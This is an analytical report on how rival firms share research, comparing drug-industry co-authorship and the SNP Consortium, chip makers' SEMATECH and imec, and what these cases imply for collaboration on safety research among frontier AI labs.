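Research on co-authorship in the drug industry has focused on universities and public institutes. Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, used papers by company scientists and publicly funded researchers to measure how connected each company was to the wider scientific community. According to the summary by Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, companies with active ties of this kind were significantly more productive in discovering drugs.

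This is a correlation, and productive companies may attract more academic partners. It is also weak evidence about rivals, because a university does not sell drugs and a company can share knowledge with it at much less risk to its sales.

Publishing can also lead to later exchanges. In *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management*, Hicks (1995) argued that companies publish partly to show that they have tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Papers build the technical reputation a company needs to trade knowledge with others. On this view, a lab might sign a joint safety paper to show that its researchers are worth talking to, and the valuable exchange would happen afterwards in private. The papers on sparse autoencoders fit this account, since researchers who had published on the method also commented on rivals' drafts.

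A much higher figure from the medical-device industry counts papers written with any outside company, whether or not it is a rival. Shermatov and colleagues studied firms with at least one device cleared for sale in the United States in radiology, cardiovascular medicine or neurology. They found that 34.9% of these firms' AI papers had at least one outside affiliation that a standard register classed as a company, which could be a supplier, a customer or a software developer as well as a rival. An academic institution was listed on 81.4% of the papers.

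Shermatov and colleagues also estimated that working with companies and clinics helped a firm bring an AI device to market more than working with universities did. Their method relies partly on the assumption that a firm's number of AI papers affects its devices only through collaboration. That is doubtful, because a firm with many AI papers probably also employs many AI engineers.

### How patents make publication safer

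Drug companies can publish their test results with less risk because they usually apply for a patent first:

1. The company finds a promising compound and applies for a patent. In most countries, it would lose the right to one if it published the compound before applying.
2. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, so the compound does not stay secret for long anyway.
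3. The company tests the compound on patients and publishes the results. Rivals can read them, but they can't sell the compound without permission until the patent expires, generally 20 years after the application.

Companies also have strong reasons to publish at the third stage. Regulators demand evidence that a drug is safe and effective, and doctors want to see it before they prescribe the drug. Rafols and colleagues note that companies also use papers as marketing, for example to promote a drug over a competitor's. Some hide their part through ghost-writing, publishing their scientists' research under the names of academics, whom readers trust more. A count of bylines can then miss the company.

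Patents protect earlier-stage research less well. If a company publishes a discovery about how a disease works, a rival can use it to develop a compound that the first company's patent does not cover.

### The SNP Consortium

In 1999, ten large drug companies agreed to pay for early research and give the results away. They wanted a map of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. Such a map would help them find genes that affect diseases or people's responses to drugs.

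Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer, Glaxo Wellcome and other companies formed the SNP Consortium with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Each company contributed about $3 million and the Trust about $14 million. Academic centres, including the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, Washington University in St. Louis and the Sanger Centre in England, did most of the laboratory work. The consortium released its data to everyone, and its members got no early access.

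Smaller genetics companies were trying to patent SNPs at the time, and the drug companies did not want to pay to use them. Once the consortium had published a SNP, it was much harder for anyone else to patent it. The consortium also filed patent applications to prove when it had found each SNP, although it did not intend to charge for their use. Each company paid about 7% of the total cost of the map, which none of them could sell as a drug, but they could still compete over what they did with it.

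The consortium originally aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. In February 2001, *Nature* published a map of 1.42 million, which combined the consortium's results with those of the publicly funded Human Genome Project. Many SNPs would therefore have become public without the drug companies, though probably more slowly.

The *Nature* paper was written mainly by researchers at the academic centres. A count of papers by rival companies would miss most of this project, although ten competitors shared its cost and could all use the results. A similar project on AI safety might produce a paper by university researchers, with a few companies named in the acknowledgements.

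### What rival chip makers shared at SEMATECH

American chip makers went further and sent their own engineers to work together. After losing market share to Japanese companies, 14 of them formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, including Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how the consortium worked and estimates its effect on members' research spending.

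Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The US Department of Defense paid just under half of the annual budget of about $200 million. Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each.

The members shared knowledge about manufacturing. SEMATECH bought and tested production equipment and passed on what it learned. An early priority was reducing the width of the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, so members kept their product plans to themselves. In a government survey, several executives reported that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through direct contact between people, and that sending staff to Austin had been useful.

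At first, SEMATECH reserved its knowledge for members for two years. Equipment makers that developed products with its help also had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, the second after strong criticism from equipment makers and non-members. Members could still get new equipment six to nine months before others. Much of the knowledge therefore reached companies that had paid nothing, but later than it reached members.

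### What happened to members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow reasoned that SEMATECH members' total spending should rise if the consortium committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to others, and fall if it let them share work they would otherwise have duplicated.

They compared 71 American semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993, six of them SEMATECH members. They adjusted for firms' ages, past research spending and lasting differences between firms, and for industry-wide changes. Membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. Without SEMATECH they would have spent about 12%, or $2.5 billion, so the estimated reduction was $300 million a year.

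Irwin and Klenow's model also shows how useful the shared research would have to be to produce this effect. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches the money, the common budget equals 28% of one member's sales. Let θ be the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH research, compared with a dollar of its own. The member can then replace research worth 28θ% of its sales. After it pays the 1% fee, its total spending falls by

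(28θ − 1)% of sales

With a fall of 1.4%, θ is about 0.086, so each dollar of shared research was worth about nine cents to any one member and $1.20 to all 14 together. The estimate is rough because the largest members paid less than 1% and the model assumes that shared research can fully replace a firm's own.

Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much faster, from 7.4% to 11.3%, and the estimate of members' savings depends on that comparison. If SEMATECH caused non-members to spend more, for example to keep up, the estimate is too high. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the adjustments missed.

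*SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. That seems to understate the statistical significance, since the four main estimates are 2.6 to 3.8 times their standard errors. But the sample contains only 32 yearly observations of members from 1988 onwards. The result still held when Irwin and Klenow left out Intel.

A fall in spending could mean that members avoided duplicate work or competed less hard. Irwin and Klenow favour the first explanation, and SEMATECH did not limit what members spent on their own research. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. But Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members got the same results for less money.

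None of this evidence comes from joint papers. Bylines could also be misleading. If engineers on loan to SEMATECH gave it as their employer, a paper by Intel and AMD staff would seem to come from a single institution.

### How knowledge spread between chip makers

Imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, also brings rival chip makers together. Companies pay to join research programmes and can send engineers to work with imec's staff. Many of the resulting papers list imec and a partner company. Nobody appears to have counted publicly how many list two competing partners. Such a count could miss much of the sharing, because two rivals can take part in the same programme and each write papers only with imec.

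Knowledge can spread between companies through several routes at once, as it did when chip makers switched from aluminium to copper wiring. IBM introduced copper, which conducts electricity better, in the late 1990s. Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, traced how other companies learned to use it. They depended on outside knowledge, mainly from IBM. Their own earlier research only partly explained how well they absorbed it, and their links to universities, other companies and research consortia also mattered.

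In Cohen and Levinthal's account, firms build absorptive capacity mainly through their own research. Lim found that a firm's own research helps it take in general scientific knowledge, while other routes are useful for knowledge specific to one technology. A small AI safety team might therefore make up for some of its inexperience through good contacts at other labs.

Publishing also relates differently to products in the two industries. Lim (2004), in *The relationship between research and innovation in the semiconductor and pharmaceutical industries*, found that new drugs depend closely on both basic and applied research, while new chips depend mainly on applied research. Many chip makers did little basic research but produced many innovations.

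The same difference appears among individual researchers. Lim compared researchers at IBM, AT&T and Intel who had the same number of papers and found that those who published more in basic research journals were less likely to patent. Such researchers obtained more patents at the drug company Merck and the chemical company DuPont. A joint paper by basic scientists at two chip makers may therefore reveal little about what either company manufactures. AI safety papers have the same problem when their authors do not train or release models.

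### Companies publish less when rivals use their research

Spillovers also affect whether companies publish at all. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that firms produce more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it.

In a 2020 version of the study, Arora and colleagues used data on 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They linked the firms' 800,000 scientific papers to about 1.3 million patents. If a firm's patent cited one of the firm's own papers, they counted this as internal use. If another firm's patent cited the paper, they gave the citation more weight the more the two firms' markets overlapped.

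They then compared each firm's output over time, adjusting for its research spending and patents. A 10% increase in internal citations was associated with about 0.7% more papers, and the same increase in rival citations with about 0.7% fewer. Both effects are small, but rival citations grew much faster than internal ones. The two were equally likely in 1990, but rival citations were twice as likely by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

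Citations and papers could move together for other reasons. For example, a promising new field may lead a company to publish more and its rivals to patent more, which would hide some of the harm from spillovers. Arora and colleagues therefore also used changes in research tax credits, which affect how much rivals patent but should not otherwise affect the company's own papers. With this method, they estimated that a 10% increase in rival citations reduced papers by about 1.4%, though they still did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

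They estimated that changes in citations could explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications over the period. This is probably too high. They appear to have multiplied a 350% rise in rival citations by 0.146, the strength of the effect in their model, to get about 50%. But a 350% rise makes citations 4.5 times as common, and a model of this kind multiplies publications by 4.5 to the power of −0.146, or 0.80, which is a fall of only 20%. Growth in internal citations offsets some of this, leaving a net fall of about 13%. The number of papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60%, so most of the decline must have other causes.

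The research most useful to a company is also the research other firms are most likely to use, so companies can't easily avoid the problem by publishing only what they use themselves. Papers cited by a company's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

The study covers all of a company's papers, whether or not rivals co-wrote them. Its main result is consistent with how AI labs tightened their publication rules after ChatGPT made their research commercially valuable. The result is less relevant to safety methods that would not help a rival win customers.

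### How AI labs compare

The table compares the conditions for sharing research in the three industries.

| | Drug companies | Chip makers | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for published research | Strong patents on compounds | Patents and know-how that is hard to copy | Mainly secrecy |
| Shared research sites | Outside centres, as in the SNP Consortium | SEMATECH and imec | None known |
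| Evidence for regulators | Trials before a drug goes on sale | Little for most chips | Some required reports |
| What a rival can learn from the product | The compound | Much of the design, less about production | How the model behaves, but little about its training |
| Papers by two or more rivals | About 3% | No known rate | No known rate |

Patents are the clearest difference between the AI and drug industries. AI companies do obtain patents, but a patent on a training method is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see how a rival trained its model. A lab that publishes such a method may be unable to stop competitors from using it, so AI labs have more reason than drug companies to keep commercially useful research secret.

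The labs also have no known equivalent of SEMATECH's site in Austin, where staff from rival companies worked together for months. The 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind is the closest known case, but it was a single project with six authors. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute does not bring the labs' researchers together. SEMATECH had advantages that the labs lack. The government paid almost half the cost, and Congress had loosened the antitrust rules for joint research in 1984.

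Chip makers could keep their designs private while they worked together on manufacturing, but AI labs may find it harder to separate shared work from competing products. To test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, a rival's researchers would have to use it and would learn how good it is. Joint work on small or open models avoids this problem, which may be one reason interpretability researchers share so much.

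Secrecy about products also limits what a rival can check. A competitor can analyse a drug or take a chip apart, but customers who use an AI model over the internet see only its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's public models in 2025 without learning how the other had trained them, so a lab may never find out if a rival adopts its training method.

Regulators could make such changes easier to see. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI medical devices, which had 1,247 entries in December 2025. Shermatov and colleagues used it to find out which firms had brought devices to market and when, so that they could compare each firm's papers with its products. The list does not show whose research went into a device. AI labs do not have to publish their reports to the European AI Office, but a public register of the safety methods behind each major model would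 let outsiders check whether a lab began using a method before or after it co-wrote a paper with a rival.
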